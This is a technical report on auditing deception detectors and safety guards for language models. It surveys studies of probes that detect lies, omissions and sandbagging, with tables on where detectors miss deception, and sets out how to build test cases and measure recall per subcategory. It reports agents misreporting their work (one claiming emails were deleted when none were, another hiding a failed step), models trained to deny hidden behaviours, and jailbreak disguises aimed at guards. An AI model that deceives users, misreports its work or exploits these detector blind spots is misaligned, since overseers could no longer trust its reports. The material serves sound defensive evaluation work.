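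Berger prepared 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one and one that is misleading but not false. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what a hippopotamus eats is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Some small models can pick out the misleading answers. When Berger told them to deceive without lying and showed them two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer for 74 of the 97 questions, Llama 3.1 8B for 67 and Mistral 7B for only 22.

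Berger then tested truth probes, which are trained to separate true statements from false ones rather than honest instructions from deceptive ones. One version was trained on bare statements, and the other on the same statements presented as answers to questions in a short dialogue.

| Model | Training format | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
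| Llama 3.1 8B | Bare statements | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogue | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bare statements | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogue | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Bare statements | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogue | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

With bare statements, recall was 23 to 36 points lower on misleading answers than on lies. In dialogue, the gap shrank to 9 points for Llama and 17 for Gemma, and false alarms also fell. The gap reversed for Mistral, but this is weak evidence because that probe was only 61% accurate at telling true statements from false ones in its own test.

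A probe that detected only falsehood would flag misleading answers no more often than honest ones, so these probes also respond to something else, which in dialogue may be relevance. The sentence about predators doesn't answer the question about hippos, but Bronston's reply sounds like an answer, so replies like his may be harder to catch. Berger also wrote all the answers in advance, so the probes read the activations of a model processing someone else's deception. The detectors flag 5% to 28% of honest answers, but developers might run them at a stricter threshold that flags only 1%, where the gap in detection rates could be larger or smaller.

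*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* examines omission in responses that Llama 3.1 70B wrote itself. Its scenarios give the model a fact and, in the spontaneous version, a motive to hide it. In one scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety log, and a user asks about an injury that would bring heavy fines if reported accurately. In the instructed version, the prompt tells the model to be honest, fabricate or omit. A classifier trained on one version then labeled responses from either version as honest, fabrication or omission.

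| Trained on | Tested on | Fabrications labelled correctly | Omissions labelled correctly | Honest responses labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 16% | 39% | 99.5% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 92.5% | 77% | 94.5% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 100% | 92% | 94% |

The second row is worrying because most deception probes are trained on instructed deception, while a deployed model that deceives its user usually does so without instructions. The danger is somewhat smaller than the table suggests, since a fabrication labelled as an omission counts as an error here but would still raise an alarm. A simpler probe that only separated honest from deceptive responses did better when trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception, with a balanced accuracy of 0.893. It reached that score only when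 trained on the last token of the prompt instead of the response.

Classifiers trained on spontaneous deception recognised omission less well than fabrication, but the reverse was true for the classifier trained on instructed cases and tested on spontaneous ones. The labels are also less reliable for omission: a language model assigned them, and in a check of 120 responses it agreed with a human about omission 82% of the time. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that probes miss omissions more than fabrications.

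### Denying knowledge, and lies learned in training

Some of the lowest scores come from models that lie about themselves. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about, which may be the world, the context or the model's own knowledge. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested several probes on four of its datasets at one fixed threshold. These are the results of a logistic-regression probe on an early layer of Mistral Small 3.1 24B:

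| Lie | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about the model itself | 0.76 | 91% |
| Giving an answer it does not believe to a question about dangerous knowledge | 0.64 | 96% |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 8% |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 1% |

Recall ranged from 96% down to 1% on this layer, and from 99% down to 0% on a deeper one. The paper doesn't give false-positive rates, but we can calculate a minimum for them from recall and AUROC. If a detector catches a share *r* of lies and flags a share *f* of honest responses, its AUROC must be at least *r*(1 − *f*). An AUROC of 0.64 with a recall of 96% therefore means the probe flagged at least a third of the honest answers. On the deeper layer, the same probe had a recall of 76% and an AUROC of 0.31 for these lies, so it must have flagged more than half.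 High recall in this table is not evidence of a good detector, but a recall of 1% does mean the detector missed almost every lie.

For denials of hazardous knowledge, the probe ranked lies below honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.14. Moustafa and colleagues point out that the same happened in the original benchmark with Llama 3.3 70B, where one probe had an AUROC of 0.12. They suggest that the model represents such a denial in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication. A simpler possibility is that a polite denial reads like a careful, honest answer. Cooney and colleagues found wrong labels in this part of the benchmark, but random labelling errors would push the AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain a value of 0.14.

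Training on the right kind of lie sometimes helped. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions or a mixture of all three. Training on omissions gave the best AUROC on denials of hazardous knowledge, while training on fabrications or exaggerations was best on lies meant to convince a user. The full mixture was not the best on any of the four datasets.

Cooney and colleagues asked whether probes also detect lies that a model has learned through training. They fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to produce 13 models, each trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. One secretly believed that the user was female. It chose feminine word forms when it translated the user's first-person sentence into French, but when asked, it said it had no information about the user's gender. To check that the models believed the opposite of what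 they said, the researchers discarded responses in which the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

The Apollo-style probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.52 on the trained models, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A follow-up probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. To find out why, the researchers removed the training and put the secret about the user's gender in the prompt instead. The Apollo-style probe still did no better than chance, so it fails on this kind of denial whether the model was trained or prompted to produce it. The follow-up probe recovered to 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had caused its decline.

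Hopkins and colleagues looked for blind spots by training detectors on some kinds of lie and testing them on others. They elicited lies from open models in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied, holding out half of the kinds of lie for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others, barely better than simply asking the model. Detectors trained on other lies were almost useless for detecting sandbagging. These detectors generate an answer, unlike probes, but the two seem to fail in similar ways. The labels are again a weak point, since about a quarter of them changed when a stronger model reviewed them.

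### One signature or several

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is heterogeneous and that no universal probe will catch all of it. The differences between datasets fit that view. But datasets of different kinds of deception also differ in topic, length, format and sometimes in the model that wrote the responses, and probes that learned any of these instead of deception would explain the differences equally well.

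An independent test used the role-playing, insider-trading and sandbagging responses from the Apollo study to train and test probes in five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on new responses from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.468 on the other two datasets. In all five models, probes trained on role-playing tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagging ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The difference in format may explain some of this, because the role-playing responses are free conversation and the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers. Even in the smallest model, a probe trained on sandbagging separated honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly, which seems more likely to reflect a formatting shortcut than a deep representation of deception.

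Only experiments that change one thing at a time can separate the two explanations, and several of them show how much superficial differences matter:

- Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, built a sandbagging detector that caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models. When both came from the same model, it caught 2%. It had learned to recognise which model was writing.
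- Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, took Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and changed the style of the test text. Probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the original text collapsed. After training on several styles, they reached about 0.98 on styles they had not seen.
- Hopkins and colleagues found that detectors carried over best between settings that looked alike on the surface. Training on one set of denied abilities helped with deliberately bad moves at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

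Other experiments use the same format throughout and still find differences between kinds of deception. The lies and misleading answers in Berger's study respond to the same questions, so topic cannot explain why probes trained on bare statements caught so many fewer of the misleading answers, though relevance might. Kumar found that a single direction in the activations gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and that combining five or more directions recovered the signal. This is evidence against a simple version of the one-signature view, in which one direction would be enough, but it doesn't show that each kind of deception has its own direction.

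The synthetic datasets of Natarajan and colleagues offer the broadest comparison, because the same procedure produced all sixteen. The probe matching a dataset's kind of deception ranked in the top three on eight of them. We would expect about three by chance if all kinds shared one signature, and nearly all sixteen if each kind had its own. Many different probes scored highly on evasion, hoax and forgery, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a shared signal. When they grouped the sixteen probes by how similarly the probes scored responses, six formed a tight cluster, most of the others fell into two looser ones, and the probe for counterfeit evidence stood alone.

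*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* adds evidence that the part shared by instructed and spontaneous deception influences what the model does. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where 1 means identical and chance gives about 0.01. The similarity increased after the researcher removed the component that distinguished the two sets of prompts, so part of the apparent difference came from the setting. Adding the instructed-fabrication direction to the model's activations in spontaneous scenarios raised its average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding random directions left the score between 4 and 7.

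These results favour the view that different kinds of deception share some of their signal, rather than all or none of it. A probe trained on simple instructed lies picks up some of that shared signal, along with much that is specific to its training format. Apart from this format effect, kinds of deception probably differ, but by less than the spread from 0.374 to 0.984 suggests. A cleaner test would have a model deceive in several ways, without instructions to do so, in the same scenarios and in responses of similar length. The study of spontaneous and instructed deception comes closest, but it covers only two kinds of deception and one model.

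Under either explanation, low recall on some kind of deception is a danger for a team that already runs a detector, but the explanation matters for predicting which other kinds the detector will miss. If format causes the misses, the detector may easily catch a kind of deception in a chat but miss it in a multiple-choice test, so testing each kind in one format is not enough.

### High AUROC, low recall

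Most of these studies report one AUROC per dataset, but an auditor needs the recall for each kind of deception at the threshold in use. A detector can have a reasonable AUROC and still have low recall. On the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, the Apollo-style probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, so it usually ranked lies above honest answers, but its balanced accuracy at the threshold was 0.52. If it flagged 1% of honest answers at that threshold, it caught about 5% of the lies.

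*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in AI agents that handle email, shopping and payments. It divides misleading reports into falsification, concealment and equivocation. In one falsification, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its query quota, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted all the ones the user wanted deleted. In one concealment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a playlist as requested, gave up on removing others and mentioned only the additions. The researchers ran transcripts from Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used that model's activations to train a probe for each kind of misleading report.

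| Share of harmless turns flagged | Falsifications caught (of 37) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 (100%) |

The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless turns, it missed four out of five falsifications. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so even at that threshold, about 15% of honest runs of that length would contain at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent.

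Adding the probes for concealment and equivocation made detection worse. At the 5% setting, the three probes together caught 29 of 39 deceptive runs, while the falsification probe alone had caught all 37 of its cases. This is probably because the limit on false alarms applied to the three probes combined, so each needed a stricter threshold.

The test can't show how well the probes detect concealment or equivocation, because the combined set had only two more deceptive runs than the falsification set. The full benchmark had more such cases. Of the 414 deceptive runs by nine models that the researchers could assign to one kind of deception, 69 were concealment and 2 were equivocation.

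## Choosing the subcategories and building test cases

A benchmark with only two cases of equivocation is too small to show whether a detector recognises equivocation. Gaps like this are common because most benchmark builders want an overall score and accept whatever mix of cases they get. An auditor looking for narrow blind spots has to choose the subcategories first and then usually build the test cases for them.

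### The detector's written scope

Every detector has a scope, which is usually written down. A guard model's scope is its policy, a prompted monitor's is its prompt, and a probe's is the definition its builders used to label the training data. Missing a subcategory outside the scope is a policy gap, while missing one inside it is a recognition failure. The auditor should report both, because the harmful case gets through either way. They should go in separate tables, because a policy gap requires a decision about what to cover, while a recognition failure requires work on the detector.

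A detector's scope depends on attack type, language and how it treats borderline content, as well as on topic. *AprielGuard* (2025) lists Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and MD-Judge as not covering jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules), and lists only its own guard as covering jailbreaks of agents. This comparison comes from a competing vendor, so an auditor should check it against each product's documentation. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 added seven languages, including Hindi and Thai but not Polish, so a miss in Polish is a policy gap. The same paper describes a guard with two variants, one that counts content labelled "needs caution" as unsafe and one that counts it as safe, so letting such content through is an error only in the first variant.

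The scope of the deception category depends on how deception is defined. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief to accomplish some outcome. A report that omits a failed test and contains no false sentence does not meet the first definition but can meet the second.

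If a guard accepts a written policy along with the text, the auditor can test whether a missing rule caused the misses by adding the rule and running the cases again. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared Llama Guard with Llama 4, a general-purpose model, under the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard frequently missed rude posts and graphic media, and it often let through targeted insults that Llama 4 flagged. These misses are recognition failures, because the policy defined both rude posts and graphic media.

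The opposite check keeps the content and changes the policy. *Shieldstral* (2026) does this in training, pairing the same content with a question about the policy it violates and a question about another policy. In an audit, a guard that flags a violent post when asked only about sexual content is probably responding to signs of harm in general.

If it is unclear from the documentation whether a subcategory is in scope, the auditor should ask the developer before running the test, because it is tempting to dismiss embarrassing misses as out of scope once the results are known.

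### Four axes and 625 cells

The next step is to list the subcategories. Suppose an auditor of a deception detector describes each case by four properties, each with five possible values.

| Axis | Values |
|---|---|
| Subject matter | Company finances, medicine, cybersecurity, the model's own abilities, the state of a task |
| Mechanism | False statement, omission, evasion, exaggeration, deliberate underperformance |
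| Form | Short English message, long English document, Spanish, Zulu, conversation of many turns |
| Setting | Open chat, customer service, coding agent, agent handling email and payments, test of abilities |

One value from each row defines a cell, such as an omission about the state of a task, in a long document, by a coding agent. There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 cells, so an audit with 100 deceptive and 100 honest cases in each would need 125,000 cases. The grid is already simplified, because it combines language, length and number of turns into one axis. Giving each its own axis of five values would produce 5⁶ = 15,625 cells.

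The auditor can first drop cells that make little sense, such as deliberate underperformance in a report on the state of a task. The auditor can then score each remaining cell from 1 to 3 on severity (how much damage one miss could do), plausibility (whether a real model or attacker would produce such a case) and distance from the detector's training data, and multiply the scores. Omission in a coding agent's final report scores high on all three because the user may release broken software, agents already conceal failures in tests, and most deception probes are trained on short statements that models were instructed to make. An exaggeration in Zulu about company finances during a test of abilities is far from the training data but not very plausible.

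A subcategory's distance from the detector's training data should count heavily when choosing subcategories, because some detectors did badly on long prompts and kinds of lie that were absent from their training. If the developer doesn't disclose the training data, the auditor can only guess this distance from published examples.

A list chosen entirely by these scores will contain what the auditor already suspects. A small systematic sample of the grid helps with that. Number the values on each axis from 0 to 4. Choose any value *a* on the first axis and any value *b* on the second, then take value *a* + *b* on the third and *a* + 2*b* on the fourth, subtracting 5 until the result is below 5. The 25 choices of *a* and *b* give 25 cells, and every pair of values from two different axes occurs in exactly one of them. If the detector misses all omissions by coding agents, one of the 25 cells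 will contain such cases, whatever their subject and form. If it misses omissions by coding agents only in Zulu, the chance that the sample includes that combination is one in five. (Where the rule produces a cell that makes no sense, the auditor has to substitute a neighbouring one and loses a pair or two.)

The best-documented example of choosing such a list comes from hate-speech detection. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) collected 59 candidate behaviours from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that filters removed posts that quoted hateful remarks to condemn them, so the researchers added tests for such posts. They kept 29 of the 59 candidates, dropping those that needed images, other languages or the surrounding conversation, and those, such as humour, where people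 disagreed about what counts as hateful. Dropping disputed behaviours is sensible for a test with clear right answers, but a detector may well do worst where people disagree, so an auditor who drops such a subcategory should list it as untested.

Crossing axes, such as language and type of slur, can also produce combinations that don't exist. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages but left out slurs with harmless second meanings and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. It has 27 tests in nine of the languages and 25 in Mandarin.

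### Where the cases come from

Real incidents are the most convincing cases, since nobody can object that they never happen. But they are scarce and include only what someone noticed. Smith and colleagues say that apparent deception outside constructed tests is often at least as hard to label as deception within them, because more things could explain the behaviour. Experts can write cases that have no precedent, but they work slowly and tend to write about what they know. Language models can write thousands of cases cheaply, but those cases share patterns particular to the model that wrote them.

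The choice of source can affect recall as much as the choice of subcategory. Waibl and colleagues report recall separately for each source of their harmful requests. These are the results for five of their 24 systems:

| System | Written by hand (300) | Existing datasets (420) | Generated (380) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.9% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0% | 80.6% | 73.6% |
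| omni-moderation | 62.0% | 76.8% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8% | 93.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 97.9% | 94.7% |

Recall was lowest on the handwritten requests for 23 of the 24 systems. The mix of topics explains a small part of this, because none of the handwritten requests concern harm to minors, a category on which most systems do well. For Claude Haiku 4.5, recall differs by 35 points between handwritten and generated requests. If an auditor filled one cell with handwritten requests and the next with generated ones, a difference of that size could look like a blind spot. Each cell should therefore have the same mix of sources, or the auditor should compare cells one source at a time.

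### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two cases that differ only in the property under test. If the detector flags one and misses the other, that property explains the difference. If an auditor instead collects two groups of cases separately, a difference in how often the detector flags them could also come from topic, length or style.

HateCheck brought this approach to hate-speech detectors. It borrows functional testing from software engineering, in which each test checks one behaviour against a known right answer. Eighteen of its 29 tests cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs and altered spellings. The other eleven cover harmless text that differs as little as possible from hateful text, such as "I love immigrants" in contrast to "I hate immigrants". Most cases come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups. Five trained annotators labelled every case. Röttger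 and colleagues removed any case that fewer than four of them labelled as intended, along with every other case from the same template, which left 3,728 cases.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on a collection of tweets. It correctly classified only 34.9% of the template sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other six groups. The sentences differed only in the word for the group, so that word must have caused the gap. Ordinary test data could hardly have isolated this effect.

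The method also applies to agents. An auditor could take a log in which three of twenty software tests failed and write three reports: an honest one, one claiming that all twenty passed, and one mentioning only the seventeen that passed. Leaving out the failures makes the last report shorter, so it needs a harmless extra sentence. Otherwise, a detector that responds to length would appear to detect omissions.

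Edited texts are less suitable for probes. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by FAR.AI's deception team, distinguishes on-policy detection, applied to text the model generated, from off-policy detection, applied to text someone else supplied, and treats it as an open question whether off-policy lie detectors are practical. A probe that misses an omission written by the auditor might still catch one written by the model. For probes, changing one thing in the scenario, letting the model respond, and then selecting responses of similar length and topic is therefore better. The resulting pairs are less closely matched but more like the text the probe will be applied to in use.

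*Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026), a recent successor to HateCheck, also uses looser pairs. It tests guards for medical AI with 4,875 pairs of prompts. For one of its four benchmarks, the researchers began with 1,800 harmful medical requests and had a language model paraphrase each one and write a legitimate request about the same condition. The two sides average 123.5 and 123.8 characters, so a detector can't tell them apart by length. These prompts can be more varied than HateCheck's templates, but the two prompts in a pair may differ in more than harmfulness. For example, the legitimate requests might all sound more clinical. One quick check is to train a classifier on short word sequences alone. If it separates the two sides easily, the detector could be using the same clues.

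*Shieldstral* describes training a guard on closely matched positive and negative examples, made by rewriting safe samples. An auditor who built test pairs for such a guard with the same method would be testing it on examples that resemble its training data. As a precaution against such overlap, Natarajan and colleagues worded their synthetic deception datasets differently from the instructions used to train the probes.

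### Harmless look-alikes

A detector that flags everything has 100% recall in every subcategory, so recall alone would reveal no blind spots. Each subcategory therefore needs its own harmless look-alikes, which share its subject, form and setting but contain nothing the detector should flag. A general collection of harmless prompts is not enough, because a detector can pass ordinary requests and still flag everything in one subcategory.

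In their jailbreak test, Waibl and colleagues put harmful and harmless requests through the same disguises. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, had the highest average jailbreak recall (95.3%) of the systems they tested, but it also flagged 81.9% of the disguised harmless requests. On the researchers' own set of attacks, its results varied greatly by disguise.

| Disguise | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
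|---|---|---|
| Buried in a data structure such as JSON or XML | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Role-play, false authority and similar framing | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Translation into a rarely used language | 83.2% | 20.2% |
| Nonsense text added at the end | 92.4% | 8.0% |

The detector has its highest recall on requests buried in data structures, but tests with harmless requests show that it cannot distinguish them from harmful ones there at all. It separates the two well when the disguise is nonsense text. Whether the failure on data structures is a fault depends on the detector's written scope. The benchmark labels a harmless request as harmless regardless of its disguise, but some disguises include instructions to ignore safety training, and a company may reasonably want to block anyone who sends those.

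HateCheck found the same pattern in simple sentences. Perspective, a commercial filter from Google's Jigsaw unit, flagged 96.4% of hateful sentences built on a negation, such as the statement that a group's lives do not matter, but also 96.2% of harmless ones, such as the statement that no member of a group deserves to die. The BERT model flagged 88.6% of explicit expressions of hatred and 78.3% of positive statements about the same groups, so it was mostly responding to the mention of a group. These detectors date from 2020, and newer ones may do better, but measuring recall alone would still miss this problem.

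The audit report should therefore give each subcategory's recall alongside the false-positive rate on its look-alikes. Kang and colleagues report both figures for the guards in their benchmark. If the two rates are nearly equal, even a high recall is no evidence that the detector recognizes the subcategory.

### Generator fingerprints

When a language model writes the test cases, a detector built on a related model may have an unfair advantage. In Waibl and colleagues' first run, Mistral's small model Ministral 3B caught about 97% of the harmful requests and led by a wide margin. An uncensored version of another Mistral model had written 380 of the 1,100 requests. The researchers suspected a fingerprint, a statistical regularity in the generator's writing that related models can detect. They used a model from outside the test to rewrite those 380 requests in a more human style and left the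 other 720 unchanged. Ministral's recall fell to about 94%, while no other system's score changed materially.

Three points of 1,100 requests is 33 requests. Only 380 had changed, so Ministral's recall on those must have fallen by about nine points. In a subcategory made up entirely of generated cases, the difference would have been the full nine points, enough to hide a moderate weakness.

The rewriting seems to have worked, though the test for this is rough. In the final results, the systems related to Mistral did 1.2 to 4.9 points better on the generated requests than on the others, and the median system did 2.8 points better. Two Claude models now show the largest differences, at 19.6 and 12.2 points. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had selected the best of the generated requests before the researchers made the final choice, and they cannot rule out that it favoured requests that Claude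 models find easy. OpenAI's omni-moderation, which had no part in the selection, also did 9.9 points better on the generated requests, so selection may not be the whole explanation. Still, an auditor should not use the tested detector or its relatives to write or filter the test requests.

Rewriting can also change what a case tests. In one generated request, the user asked how to set up a shell company to hide their true sources of income. In the rewritten version, the user asks about an anonymous offshore company "for money laundering purposes", which states the crime outright and is probably easier to flag. Someone therefore has to reread the cases after rewriting. Using the same generator for the harmful cases and their look-alikes, as *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* does, also helps, because a detector then can't separate them by differences in the generators' styles.

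### Labelling deception

People can usually judge whether a request is harmful by reading it, but whether a response is deceptive also depends on what the model believed and was trying to do. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers still lack the clearly labelled examples needed to evaluate a detector of strategic deception. They describe three difficulties.

Some misleading behaviour is only a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably has no plan to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests habit more than strategy. Auditors can test a model in a similar way by changing what the listener knows, or what the model stands to gain, and seeing whether its behaviour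 changes.

A model may also treat the scenario as fiction. In one case from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with the lie and stage directions about its posture and expression. The reply would count as dishonest under MASK, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model meant to fool anyone. When they asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If a probe does not flag such a reply, it may have missed a lie or correctly classified the reply as acting, so some of the low scores on MASK are hard to interpret.

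Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. They thought the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make the claim sincere, though a tester who relied on Gemini's usual answer would have labelled it a lie.

An auditor can reduce these problems but not remove them. To check what a model believed, Cooney and colleagues kept only the trivia questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt, though they acknowledge that a role-playing prompt might change the belief. For models trained to lie about themselves, they added control questions in the same format. One dataset has 78 questions about the user's gender, which the model had learned to conceal, and 80 control questions about matters such as age and hair colour, where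 it had nothing to conceal. The control questions serve as harmless look-alikes for deception, so a detector that flags both groups equally is reacting to the kind of question rather than to deception.

Belief checks matter because a model trained to say false things may not know they are false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models trained to have hidden behaviours and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about, so both high and low detection rates on such models are hard to interpret.

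Building the test set is also circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. The test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can already expose. Cooney and colleagues say that relying on written reasoning to verify beliefs partly explains why a judge that reads the same reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Smith and colleagues add that labels taken only from written reasoning would count all unspoken deception as honest. A probe that caught such a case would then be scored as raising a false alarm.

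Instructed deception is easier to label, because the tester knows what the prompt asked for, but an audit also needs spontaneous cases, which are closer to what a deployed model does. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* labelled the instructed cases by the instruction and the spontaneous ones with a language model as judge, so differences in recall between the two groups may partly reflect differences in label quality. The study also planned to include distortion, but the researcher had difficulty getting the model to distort facts spontaneously. An auditor with the same problem should report spontaneous distortion as untested, because a lack of examples is not evidence that the behaviour never occurs.

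### How label errors create and conceal blind spots

Suppose that a share *e* of the cases labelled as deceptive are in fact honest. If the detector's true recall is *r* and it flags a share *f* of honest cases, its measured recall is

(1 − *e*) × *r* + *e* × *f*

If a detector has a true recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 2%, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, its measured recall is about 73%, and it appears to have a 24-point gap that doesn't exist. That rate of label errors is realistic, since a stronger model changed about a quarter of the labels in one of the lie-detection studies in the previous section. The judge in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* made similar errors when scoring omission. It sometimes gave a response a high score because a detail was missing, even though the response contained everything the user's question required.

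Even careful checking leaves some doubtful labels. One request that Waibl and colleagues approved as harmful for their benchmark asks how to avoid being recognised at a group sex event. Nothing in it suggests that anyone is under age or unwilling, so a guard that allows it is arguably right.

Errors can also hide a real blind spot. For example, a detector might catch 5% of omissions and 97% of plain falsehoods. If 30% of the cases labelled as omissions also contain a plain falsehood, its measured recall on omissions rises to about 33%. The gap is still visible but looks much less serious.

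The worst errors are those that the labeller and the detector share. For example, a test set might contain 100 omissions, 20 obvious and 80 subtle. If the detector catches 18 of the obvious ones and 4 of the subtle ones, its true recall is 22%. But if the labeller recognises only the obvious ones and marks the rest as honest, measured recall is 18 out of 20, or 90%. This can happen when a language model labels the cases and the detector is a related model or a probe trained on the first model's labels. Using people or an unrelated model as a second labeller makes shared errors less likely, provided they cannot see the detector's output.

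If auditors recheck only the cases a detector missed and delete those with wrong labels, measured recall can only go up. They should also review a random sample of the flagged cases in the same way, along with some of the cases labeled harmless, which may include harmful ones that everyone overlooked.

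## Measuring recall in each subcategory

Once an auditor has chosen the subcategories and built the cases, measuring recall is mostly counting, but interpreting the counts is harder. If a detector flags 23 of 30 evasive answers, its true recall on evasion could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 88%. If the audit covers fifty subcategories, one or two will probably appear to have low recall by chance.

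### Fixing the threshold and the rules

Recall depends on the threshold and on settings such as whether Qwen Guard's middle label counts as harmful, so the auditor should use the deployed product's threshold and settings and not change them. If the developer has not chosen a threshold, the auditor should set one before scoring any target cases, using separate harmless traffic and a false-positive rate acceptable for the product. This takes a lot of harmless traffic, because a detector that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts could still have an actual false-positive rate of 1.3%.

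The auditor also needs a rule for cases that get no verdict, and the rule should match how the product treats them. Waibl and colleagues got no usable answer from the model gpt-oss-20b on 19.7% of the prompts in their input test, and they left those prompts out of its recall. In a single subcategory, leaving such cases out could hide a blind spot. Suppose a detector flags 60 of 100 cases, passes 10 and gives no verdict on 30. Its recall is 86% if the auditor ignores the 30, 60% if the product lets them through and 90% if the product blocks them.

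The test itself has five steps:

1. Write down the detector's version and threshold, the subcategories, the number of cases in each and the lowest acceptable recall (the floor).
2. Run every target case and every harmless look-alike through the detector as it runs in the product.
3. For each subcategory, calculate recall, a 95% interval and the false-positive rate on the look-alikes.
4. Build fresh cases for any subcategory that seems to fail, and measure its recall again.
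5. Weight the subcategories by how common they are to estimate overall recall.

The minimum acceptable recall belongs in the first step because an auditor who has already seen a recall of 78% can easily argue that 75% was always good enough.

### Intervals for small samples

Stratified recall is recall calculated separately in each subcategory. If subcategory *k* has *n*ₖ target cases and the detector flags *c*ₖ of them, then

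*R*ₖ = *c*ₖ / *n*ₖ

The textbook 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*R*(1 − *R*)/*n*). It works badly on small samples. For a detector that catches 29 of 29 cases, it runs from 100% to 100%, implying no uncertainty. For one that catches 1 of 20, it runs from −5% to 15%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small test sets and found that with 100 cases, these 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which did well even on very small samples.

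With *p* for the observed recall and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a detector catches 80 of 100 cases, this gives a range of about 71% to 87% for its recall. For the detector in the running example, which caught 1 of 20 omissions, the range is 1% to 24%. Twenty cases are too few to estimate recall on omissions precisely, but they are enough to show that it is far below the detector's 97% recall on common kinds of deception.

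### How many cases

Ruling out a weakness takes more cases than finding a severe one. Suppose the auditor wants to show that recall in a subcategory is above 90%. If it were exactly 90%, the chance of catching 29 cases out of 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or 0.047, and a lower recall would make it smaller still. So 29 cases without a miss support a recall above 90% at 95% confidence. (The Wilson interval for 29 out of 29 starts at 88% because it is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

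If the auditor makes this claim about 50 subcategories, the 5% chances of error add up. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests, so each test gets 0.05/50 = 0.001. The required number of cases without a miss rises to 66 per subcategory, because 0.9⁶⁶ is just under 0.001.

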